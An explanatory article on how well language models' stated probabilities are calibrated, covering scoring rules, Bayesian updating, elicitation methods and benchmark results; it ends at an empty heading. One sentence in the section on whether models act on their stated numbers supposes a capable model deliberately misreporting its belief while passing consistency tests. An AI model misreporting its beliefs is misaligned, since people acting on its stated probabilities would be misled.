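# How well calibrated are AI systems' probability estimates, and how do they respond to small changes in evidence?

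## What makes a stated probability good?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next. People can ask it for a probability in ordinary language, just as they would ask for a fact. They might ask how likely a ceasefire is by March, how likely a drug is to suppress a particular gene, or how likely the model's last answer is to be correct. The model's stated probability is the number it writes in reply, between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 100%. Researchers, companies and other programs increasingly act on these numbers. For example, software can use a threshold to decide whether to flag a claim, hand a case to a human or run one experiment rather than another.

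A stated probability is harder to check than an answer. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen, that one case doesn't prove the model wrong. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the mid-twentieth century, mostly for weather forecasts. Their tools compare probabilities with outcomes, and they apply to language models almost unchanged. Bayes' rule governs a separate matter, which is how far a probability should move when new evidence arrives. A forecaster's probabilities can match outcomes well even if the forecaster updates them badly, and vice versa.

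### An event, or the model's own answer

Sometimes the questioner chooses the proposition that the model assigns a probability to. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark built from 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a given drug lowers the activity of a given gene in a given line of cancer cells. The model reads up to sixteen results from related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. Every model gets the same true and false hypotheses, regardless of its answers.

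In other tests, a model estimates the probability that its own answer is correct, which researchers call verbalized confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked each for an answer from A to D and a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the answer was right. How often the answers are right depends on the model's own ability, so a model that gets 80% of the questions right can match the frequencies exactly by giving 80% every time, even if it has no idea which answers are wrong. Good verbalized confidence therefore doesn't guarantee good forecasts about the world, or vice versa.

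### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the things it forecasts turn out true. About 70% of the things it gives 70% should turn out true, and likewise for every other probability it states. Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram, which groups forecasts by stated probability and plots that probability on the horizontal axis against the share that came true on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean that the stated probabilities are too low, and points below it mean that they are too high, which most papers on verbalized confidence call overconfidence. For forecasts of events, "overconfidence" often means instead that the probabilities are too close to 0 and 100%, such as 95% where 80% would be right and 5% where 20% would be.

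Discrimination is the ability to give true cases higher probabilities than false ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true case has a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so if a well-calibrated forecaster halved all of them, its AUROC would stay the same but its probabilities would be too low.

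To turn a reliability diagram into one number, most papers compute the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the N forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, measures the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by the number of forecasts n in it:

ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |average stated probability − share that came true|

The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and a wide bin can hide errors. Suppose half of a forecaster's estimates are 62% and the other half are 68%, but 72% of the first group and 58% of the second come true. A single bin from 60% to 70% has an average forecast of 65% and a frequency of 65%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 65% raises the ECE to 10 points. Small samples, by contrast, can make a forecaster look worse than they are. Twenty forecasts of 70% from a perfectly calibrated forecaster will show an average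 gap of about 8 points by chance, and such gaps don't cancel between bins because the ECE uses their absolute values.

So the estimate can err in either direction, as *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations, and adding bins does not always help. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that no estimator avoids the problem without assumptions about the data. The problem is worse for language models because they mostly give a few round numbers. When Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, each used only 15 to 28 distinct values, and its three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. Most bins are then nearly empty, and it can matter whether a programmer puts an answer of exactly 90% in the bin above or below that edge. Some researchers, including Igoe and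 colleagues, use a smoothed version of ECE without bins. Small differences in ECE between papers that bin differently probably mean little.

### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the thing is true and 0 if not. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Its main virtue takes two lines to prove. If the true probability is q, the expected score of a forecaster who states p is

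q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so stating the true probability is the unique best policy.

A forecaster does not know q, but the same algebra holds if q is the probability the forecaster believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if a forecaster can never expect to do better by reporting something other than its real belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Many natural-looking scores are not proper, including the absolute difference between p and y. If a forecaster believes 60%, reporting 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.48, while reporting 100% gives 0.40, so the score rewards exaggeration. Proper scores are attractive as training rewards because they never favor misreporting.

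The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and it penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does. If something turns out false, a forecast of 90% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of 2.3 (with natural logarithms). A forecast of 99.9% gets 0.998 and 6.9, and a forecast of exactly 100% gets 1 and infinity. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those, so its average log score would be infinite unless someone first capped its forecasts below 100%. This is a good practical reason for the Brier score's dominance in work on language models.

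Two differences in convention can confuse readers who compare papers. Gneiting and Raftery write scores as rewards, so higher is better, while most work on language models treats them as penalties. Some authors also sum the squared error over all possible outcomes, which doubles every Brier score on a yes/no question because it counts the error for both "yes" and "no".

### The forecaster who always says 50%

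If half the questions in a set have the answer "yes", a forecaster that says 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated, because half of the things it gives 50% come true. Its Brier score is 0.25, since the squared error on each question is 0.5² = 0.25 whichever way the answer goes. Its AUROC is 0.5, because its forecasts provide no information about which questions have the answer "yes".

Three more invented forecasters, for comparison with this one, face the same 100 questions. Each can sort them into a likely pile of 50, of which 40 are true, and an unlikely pile of 50, of which 10 are true. They differ only in the probabilities they give to the piles.

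| Forecaster | Says of likely pile | Says of unlikely pile | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Calibrated | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| Too extreme | 99% | 1% | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.196 |
| Too low | 30% | 2% | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.301 |

The forecaster in the bottom row knows a lot about the questions but still scores worse than the one who knows nothing. Something similar happens with real models. On EDB-Bio, which has equal numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses, Igoe and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.737 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 0.752 for Claude Opus 5. Neither model's Brier score was significantly better than 0.25, because their probabilities tended to be too low.

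A Brier score of 0.25 is the no-skill baseline only for balanced questions, where half the cases are true. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that a forecaster who always states the base rate q, the overall share of true cases, scores q(1 − q). For events that happen a tenth of the time, that is 0.09, which looks much better than 0.25 but reflects no skill. On Confidence Bench, a model that guesses among four options and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. A Brier score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score from always stating the base rate on the same questions. Forecasters often report the proportional improvement over that reference, called a skill score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is, though for the Brier score the problem shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

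Statisticians have long split proper scores into parts that say where a bad score comes from. In the version that Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, uses,

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast, 0.25 in the table. Miscalibration is how much the forecaster's score would fall if it replaced each probability it gives with how often the event happens when it gives that probability. Discrimination is how much lower the score is from forecasting those frequencies than from forecasting the base rate. For the calibrated forecaster the sum is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16, and for the one that is too extreme it is 0.036 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.196. For the constant forecaster, miscalibration and discrimination are both zero.

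Resin's case study shows how calibration error can mislead when used alone. An earlier paper had compared ways of correcting image classifiers' probabilities, judged them by a calibration error, and found one variant of histogram binning (which replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin) clearly the best. Resin rescored the same predictions. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this method cut miscalibration to about a seventh of its original level, averaged over seven classifiers. But it also more than doubled the Brier score and the number of misclassified images, because it removed most of the distinctions between images. The same arithmetic applies to language models, which is a reason to distrust any claim of better calibration reported without a Brier score or an AUROC.

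### Evidence in odds

Bayes' rule says how a probability should change when evidence arrives, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis with probability p are p / (1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1 and 90% is odds of 9. The prior is the probability before the evidence and the posterior the probability after it. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a laboratory result turns up in 60% of cases where a hypothesis is true and in 50% of cases where it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, which is weak evidence. This is what it should do from four starting points:

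| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.133 | 11.8% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.2 | 54.5% | +4.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 10.8 | 91.5% | +1.5 |
| 99% | 99 | 118.8 | 99.2% | +0.2 |

The evidence is equally strong in every row, but the change in percentage points is three times larger at 50% than at 90%. For weak evidence, the change is roughly p(1 − p) times the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. A model that always raised its estimate by 4.5 points would be treating the same result as much stronger evidence at 90% than at 50%, and from 99% its estimate would exceed 100%.

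Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the weight of evidence, and the statistician I. J. Good stated the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Alan Turing's unit for this weight was the ban. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, so the weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. According to Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, one deciban, a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, is roughly the smallest weight that human judgment can perceive. The result in the example weighs 0.8 decibans, slightly less than that.

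Good also explains why the difference between posterior and prior is a poor measure of evidence. Moving from 50% to 75% takes a likelihood ratio of 3, but no finite amount of evidence can produce the same 25-point move from 75% to 100%. Weights of evidence, however, add up when results are independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. A result with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 weighs 0.79 decibans, so ten such results weigh 7.9 and should take a forecaster from 50% to 86%. Ten copies of one result weigh only 0.79 in total, because the copies add no new evidence.

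Igoe and colleagues use the same formula in reverse. They ask a model for its probability before and after it sees a piece of evidence, and the change in log-odds is the weight the model in effect gave the evidence, whatever its prior was. Rounded answers make this measurement less precise. If a model answers only in multiples of five percent, its smallest possible increase from 90% is to 95%, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of 2.1. Evidence with a ratio of 1.2 would therefore either leave its answer unchanged or move it too far.

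### Why a calibrated forecaster can still misuse evidence

The constant forecaster has already settled part of this. It is perfectly calibrated on balanced questions and never updates, however strong the evidence.

Calibration can miss less obvious failures because it measures averages. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% in each of a thousand cases, but the evidence it read justifies 90% in half of them and 50% in the other half. Seventy per cent of the thousand come true, so the point falls on the diagonal of the reliability diagram even though the model misread the evidence in every case. A model may also ignore the experiments it is shown and answer from general knowledge of which genes tend to respond to drugs. If that knowledge is sound, its probabilities can be calibrated and even discriminate fairly well. Igoe and colleagues make this point about their own benchmark, so they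 also ask for a probability before showing any experiments and again after each one.

Averages also hide contradictions between answers. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns 70% to "the claim is supported" and 60% to "the claim is not supported" for the same case. Measuring accuracy or calibration on only one form of the question would not reveal the contradiction. Better ranking also doesn't guarantee better updating. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a study of intensive-care records, showing a model its own previous estimate slightly raised the AUROC, a measure of ranking, from 0.574 to 0.582, while the average error of its estimates grew by 3.4 points.

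A model can also respond correctly to evidence and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it starts at 10% on questions where half the hypotheses are true, then multiplies its odds by exactly the right likelihood ratio each time. Its probabilities will be badly calibrated until it has seen a lot of evidence. Correcting only its prior would not necessarily help, because leaving the later probabilities unchanged alters the implied updates and may make them worse. *BASIL* (2025), a study of how models shift their probabilities to agree with users, found that calibrating only the priors increased the distance from Bayes' rule, while rescaling the posteriors as well reduced it.

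### Two senses of "predictable"

A model should update its probability by Bayes' rule, so that anyone who knows the prior and the likelihood ratio can calculate the new probability before the model answers. For example, a prior of 50% and a likelihood ratio of 1.2 give a posterior of 54.5%. Stronger evidence should move the probability further, and irrelevant text should not move it at all.

But before the evidence is in, a forecaster should not be able to predict which way its probability will move on average. If it expects the probability to rise on average, it should already have raised it. In the laboratory example, the forecaster starts at 50%, so the chance of seeing the result is 55% (the average of 60% and 50%). Seeing it raises the probability to 54.5%. Not seeing it has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 and lowers the probability to 44.4%. Weighted by their chances, the two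 posteriors average exactly 50%, the same as the prior. This holds for any evidence and any prior.

A forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of an update, so the common short version of this rule, "the direction of an update should be unpredictable", is not quite right. Suppose a forecaster gives a hypothesis a 90% probability, then runs a check that always passes if the hypothesis is true and passes half the time if it is false. The check will pass with a probability of 95%, so the forecaster can be nearly sure that its estimate will rise. But the estimate will rise only to 94.7%, and in the remaining 5% of cases it will fall to zero. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes the same balance between likely weak evidence in one direction and unlikely strong evidence in the other.

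The rule also applies only to what the forecaster knows at the time. Someone who already knows the outcome should expect updates to move towards it on average. In the laboratory example, the expected posterior is 50.5% if the hypothesis is true and 49.5% if it is false. According to Good, Turing knew in 1941 that, in general, the expected weight of evidence in favour of the truth is never negative. So a record of forecasts that moved gradually towards the right answer is no sign of a fault. Updates are suspicious when the starting probability alone predicts their direction, such as when high probabilities tend to go higher and low ones tend to go lower. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test that needs no knowledge of the outcomes.

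## How is a probability obtained from a language model?

All of these scores and tests need a probability from the model. Researchers have at least five ways to get one, which can give quite different numbers for the same question. Three need only the text that a model writes, so they work with any chatbot. The other two need numbers from inside the model, which companies often keep private.

### Asking for a number

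The simplest method is to ask:

> In what year did the Suez Canal open? Give your answer, then the probability (0–100%) that it is correct.

For a future event, the prompt can ask for the probability directly (e.g. "What is the probability that the central bank will cut interest rates in March?"), because the model has no answer of its own to judge.

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were the first to show that this could produce calibrated numbers, but they had to train the model for it. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. Each question came with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. They then tested the model on new types of question. On questions with several right answers, such as naming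 a prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, better than the 0.341 from always giving the constant that had worked best in training. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant (0.155 against 0.153).

### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a particular answer is not a direct measure of the model's confidence in the claim because, as Lin and colleagues pointed out, it also reflects uncertainty about how to word the claim. For example, "1869", "in 1869" and "November 1869" all give the same year, so the probability of that year is split among them.

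Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this by making the model choose between two fixed labels. Their prompt looks roughly like this:

> Question: In what year did the Suez Canal open? Proposed answer: 1869. Is the proposed answer (A) true or (B) false? The proposed answer is:

The model's confidence, called P(True), is the probability it assigns to "(A)" as the next token. The same method works for events, with "Yes" and "No" as the labels. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. With twenty examples, the largest model's P(True) was reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and long mathematical solutions.

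Token probabilities have no rounding problem, but later training can distort them. Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer and so makes them more probable. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model looked badly calibrated, but that applying the same flattening adjustment to all its probabilities largely corrected this on three sets of questions. They warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways that no such adjustment could correct.

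*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on simple visual choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast, and measured the gap between the scores each model gave to the two possible answers. Among images of equal difficulty, a larger gap meant that the model was more likely to be right. As the images got easier, the gap grew when the model was right and shrank when it was wrong. A noisy measurement of the evidence would behave this way, because when the evidence is strong, noise that pushes the measurement to the wrong side usually pushes it only just past the midpoint. In complex visual reasoning, the gap still predicted whether the model was right, but it no longer changed with difficulty in this way. Token probabilities may therefore reflect the strength of the evidence well in simple choices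 but less clearly in hard ones.

A hybrid method asks the model for a number, then averages all the numbers it might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. If the model gives 60% to "70", 30% to "75" and 10% to "80", the estimate is 72.5%, which falls between the answers it would write. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) describes a forecasting system that uses this method with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The system had a Brier score of 0.186 on 72 forecasts, against 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. The system also searched the news and applied a correction learned from other forecasts, so it is unclear how much the averaging contributed.

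### Asking ten times, or for several answers

Another method is to ask the model the plain question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and count how often each answer appears. If seven of the ten answers are 1869, the confidence is 70%. This method needs only the model's text output, but it takes ten times as much computation, and someone (usually another model) has to decide which differently worded answers match. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the method gives 100% confidence to a wrong answer.

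A cheaper option is to ask for the alternatives in a single reply:

> In what year did the Suez Canal open? Give your four best guesses and the probability that each is correct.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared all of these methods on chat models of the time. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5 had a calibration error of 0.140 when its probabilities came from agreement among ten samples and 0.068 when it stated a number, with no special training. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, the error from agreement was 0.451. Asking for four guesses helped most on science exam questions, where it cut GPT-4's error from 0.201 to 0.056. But a measure of how well GPT-4's confidence ranked its answers fell slightly, from 0.843 to 0.815, so the extra guesses lowered its confidence overall without helping it distinguish its right answers from its wrong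 ones.

Many of the models were closed, so Tian and colleagues estimated the token probabilities from ten samples instead of reading them directly. People often cite this work as showing that stated numbers are better calibrated than token probabilities in chat models, which slightly overstates the result.

### Probing the model's activations

The fifth method obtains a probability from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute while processing text. A researcher gives the model a few thousand questions with known answers, records the activations, and trains a probe (a small classifier) to predict from them whether the model will be right. The prompt contains only the question, such as "In what year did the Suez Canal open?", and doesn't ask about confidence. The trained probe can then supply a probability for new questions with almost no extra computation.

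Kadavath and colleagues tried a forerunner of this method in 2022. They added an extra output to their model and trained the whole model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Poor transfer to new kinds of question is still the usual concern about probes.

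*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several methods on one small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, using 1,000 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance, because 97.7% of the numbers were at the top of the scale. A measure based on the probabilities of the first token reached 0.701, and probes reached between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on where in the model they were applied. The study also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten repeated samples, but this seems to be based on how many samples were correct, which requires the answer key. Measuring only whether the samples agreed would probably give a lower AUROC.

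### What has changed since 2023

Current models state probabilities without special training, and asking for them has become the default, partly because token probabilities have become harder to use. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* that token probabilities are unavailable for most of the best reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Even where they are available, a probability read straight after the question doesn't reflect any change the reasoning would have made.

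Researchers have also begun to study how stated probabilities are flawed as measurements, and to look inside open models to find where these numbers come from.

### Round numbers near the ends of the scale

The models in Dai and Wang's tests used only a few values, clustered near the top of the scale. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, on 42% of questions, and was right on 85% of those. About 94% of its estimates were multiples of five.

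These habits persist when the scale changes. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's confidence ratings were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, 9% of its ratings and 18% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell clearly outside the permitted range. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' ratings stayed close to 100 and became a worse guide to which answers were right. None of this should happen if a model forms a precise estimate and then converts it to the scale in the prompt, so the rating seems to depend partly on which numbers the model tends to write.

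Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which slightly improved the confidence estimates of every model they tried. On a measure where 1 means that the estimates keep all the information the model had for the task itself, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. But a scale from 0 to 20 has only 21 values, as many as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100, so it can't register a two-point change in probability any better than answers in multiples of five can.

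### How people rate the same inferences

Models' estimates also cluster near the ends of the scale when they rate how likely something is in the world, rather than how likely their own answer is to be right. Kamath and colleagues took 105 items from an existing commonsense question set and split each into two everyday inferences, such as inferring from a flat bicycle tire that its owner pumps air into it. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each conclusion was, from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each one 30 times using the same guide to the scale.

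People's ratings clustered at the bottom, middle and top of the scale, with many in between. The models rarely used the middle, though GPT-5 used it more than the others. The models' medians were close to people's when people found a conclusion very likely or very unlikely, but often far away when people's median was near the middle. Noise in the human data is unlikely to explain these differences, since a second group of people who rated 30 of the items produced almost the same averages (a rank correlation of 0.98). On those 30 items, no model's median differed significantly between low and high reasoning effort.

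These inferences have no recorded outcomes, so the study cannot show whether the people or the models were better calibrated. The models' ratings also varied less than the people's, which is unsurprising because thirty answers from one model are more like one person answering thirty times than like thirty people. Pooling the ratings of all the models is a fairer comparison, and it brought their distribution closer to the people's, though the second group of people came closer still.

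### Where the number comes from

A language model might compute its confidence only when asked for it, or it might form an estimate while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence that models form the estimate while answering, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Information about confidence collects at the line break just after the answer, before the model has processed any request for a rating. Later layers then carry it to the position where the model writes its rating.

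They showed this by interfering with the model. In one experiment, they took the activations at that line break from a question where the model's confidence was low and inserted them into a question where it was high. The model's stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. In another, they blocked the final position from drawing directly on the question and answer, which had no more effect than blocking an irrelevant position. Blocking its access to the line break changed the rating about twice as often (21% of cases against 10%). Most of these interventions had only partial effects, so other routes probably contribute too.

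The stated number also reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's activations at the line break explained 38%. Still, the answer's average token probability was slightly better than the stated number at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71).

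In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked whether models have better information about their own accuracy than they state. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe picks out a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular, stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. They report the same result for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and across four sets of questions covering mathematics, exam subjects, trivia and misconceptions.

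A low cosine is limited evidence that the two signals are separate, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Two probes could also miss something that the signals share. Miao and Ungar therefore compared sets of ten directions for each signal and found them almost as far apart as random sets. When they deleted all ten accuracy directions, the confidence probe kept at least 96% of its predictive power. The sets still overlapped somewhat, with a correlation of up to 0.40 between the closest combinations.

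They conclude that the model has the information but fails to use it when it writes the number, and they then steer stated confidence towards the internal estimate. This is plausible for the models they studied, which are small. Their conclusion also concerns a particular kind of confidence, since in their main prompt they ask the model how likely it is to solve a problem and tell it not to solve it. Kumaran's team asked about an answer that was already written, and found that the stated number was informative.

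A second result from the same paper needs more caution. Using a different method to find the directions, Miao and Ungar measured a cosine as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it had to rate and solve in one reply. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But their combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, so the written reasoning came too late to cause the reversal. The instruction to do both tasks may have caused it instead.

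### Does the model act on the number?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that says a patient has a 30% chance of heart disease also makes decisions as though the chance were 30%. The test assumes nothing about how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm. The model is asked for a probability in one conversation and, in another, to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, so that neither answer can influence the other.

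Their first test is whether the stated probability includes all the relevant information in the model's decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill, and 30 of them are ill. When asked separately for a diagnosis, it calls 40 patients ill and 60 healthy. If 18 of the 40 are ill (45%) but only 12 of the 60 (20%), the stated probability is perfectly calibrated but leaves out information that affected the diagnoses. If an agent really acted on its stated probability, its decisions would add no information about who is ill.

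The second test is whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Decisions may be partly random, but a higher probability of illness should shift them towards the options that are worth more if the patient is ill.

Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with 200 cases from each of four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, and Llama 4 Scout failed by the most. Adding its decision to its stated probability cut the error in predicting the patient's true condition by 15% on average, compared with 5–6% for the others. Heart disease was the worst task, at 16% across models. Recalibrating the probabilities did not remove the problem.

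The models did better on the second test. Decisions moved clearly in the right direction in nine combinations of model and case type, and the results for six more were consistent with this but inconclusive. Decisions moved clearly in the wrong direction only for Llama 4 Scout on the fever cases.

Failing the first test shows that the number is an incomplete summary of what drives the decision, but not that the model is concealing a belief. Rounding alone could cause a failure. If a model reports internal estimates of 28% and 32% both as 30%, its decisions can still reflect the difference. Random variation between replies could also cause a failure.

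Passing both tests would not show much about what a model believes either. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both exactly when some roughly rational agent who held the stated belief could have produced the same behavior. A sufficiently capable model could pass while deliberately misreporting its belief. The tests also cover only the cases and decisions that the experimenter chose. For the stronger models, it is reasonable to conclude that the stated probability is quite informative about what the model will do, but anyone relying on it for a particular task should check it on that task first.

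### Choosing a method

Access often settles the choice, and for most of the leading models that means working with text alone.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Text only | A few extra words | Round values, crowded near the ends of the scale |
| Token probability of "True" or "Yes" | Probabilities of next tokens | One short extra query | Unavailable for most top reasoning models; RLHF can distort it |
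| Agreement among samples | Text only | Ten or so full answers | A repeated mistake looks like certainty |
| Several candidates with probabilities | Text only | One longer answer | Lowers overconfidence but may not improve ranking |
| Probe on activations | The model's internals, plus questions with known answers | Training once, then almost nothing | Often transfers poorly to new kinds of question |

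## How well calibrated are models' stated probabilities?

Models' stated probabilities are much better calibrated on some tasks than on others. On short questions with known answers, the best models of early 2026 stated confidence within about seven to nine percentage points of their accuracy, while the worst model in the same test was off by 34. When forecasting world events, leading models can get within about four points if they see news and market prices. But when a model estimates its chance of solving a research problem, the estimate can be 50 points too high.

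### Confidence in the model's own answers

The broadest recent comparison is Confidence Bench. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there (such as the color of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on April 1, 2026). They kept the questions private so no model could have trained on them, and asked each model every question three times. One human volunteer also answered the questions, with internet access and a minute for each.

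The last column of the table is the base-rate score, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which a model would get by stating its own overall accuracy every time.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Brier score | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
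| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
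| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Only the bottom five models scored worse than random guessing with 25% confidence (0.1875), the benchmark's "calibrated-random baseline". This is an odd standard, because the random guesser scores well by being usually wrong and having low confidence. A model that got 67% of the questions right and always gave 67% confidence would be perfectly calibrated and much more useful, but it would score 0.221, worse than the baseline. The last column is a fairer reference, since it shows the score for a constant confidence. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than that, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about the same, and Claude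 Sonnet 4 did slightly worse. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did badly. Nearly all its ratings were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The last column also helps explain why the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro got more questions right than Claude Opus 4.6, which by itself should have given it a better Brier score. The two tied because Claude's confidence was more informative, improving on a constant confidence level by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini's. Claude also had the smaller calibration error, and the gap was wider on a smoothed, bin-free version of the measure (0.059 against 0.115). Which model is best calibrated depends on the measure, though. By ordinary ECE, GPT-5 with standard reasoning was marginally ahead of Claude, and the volunteer beat every model.

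More reasoning seems to help up to a point, since GPT-5 did worse on the low reasoning setting than on the other two. The smaller GPT-5 models also beat GPT-5 on low, but this may be partly an artifact of how refusals are scored. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time, mostly because it declined to reproduce copyrighted text. The scoring rules count a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which scores better than a confident wrong answer.

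### Confidence before a hard problem

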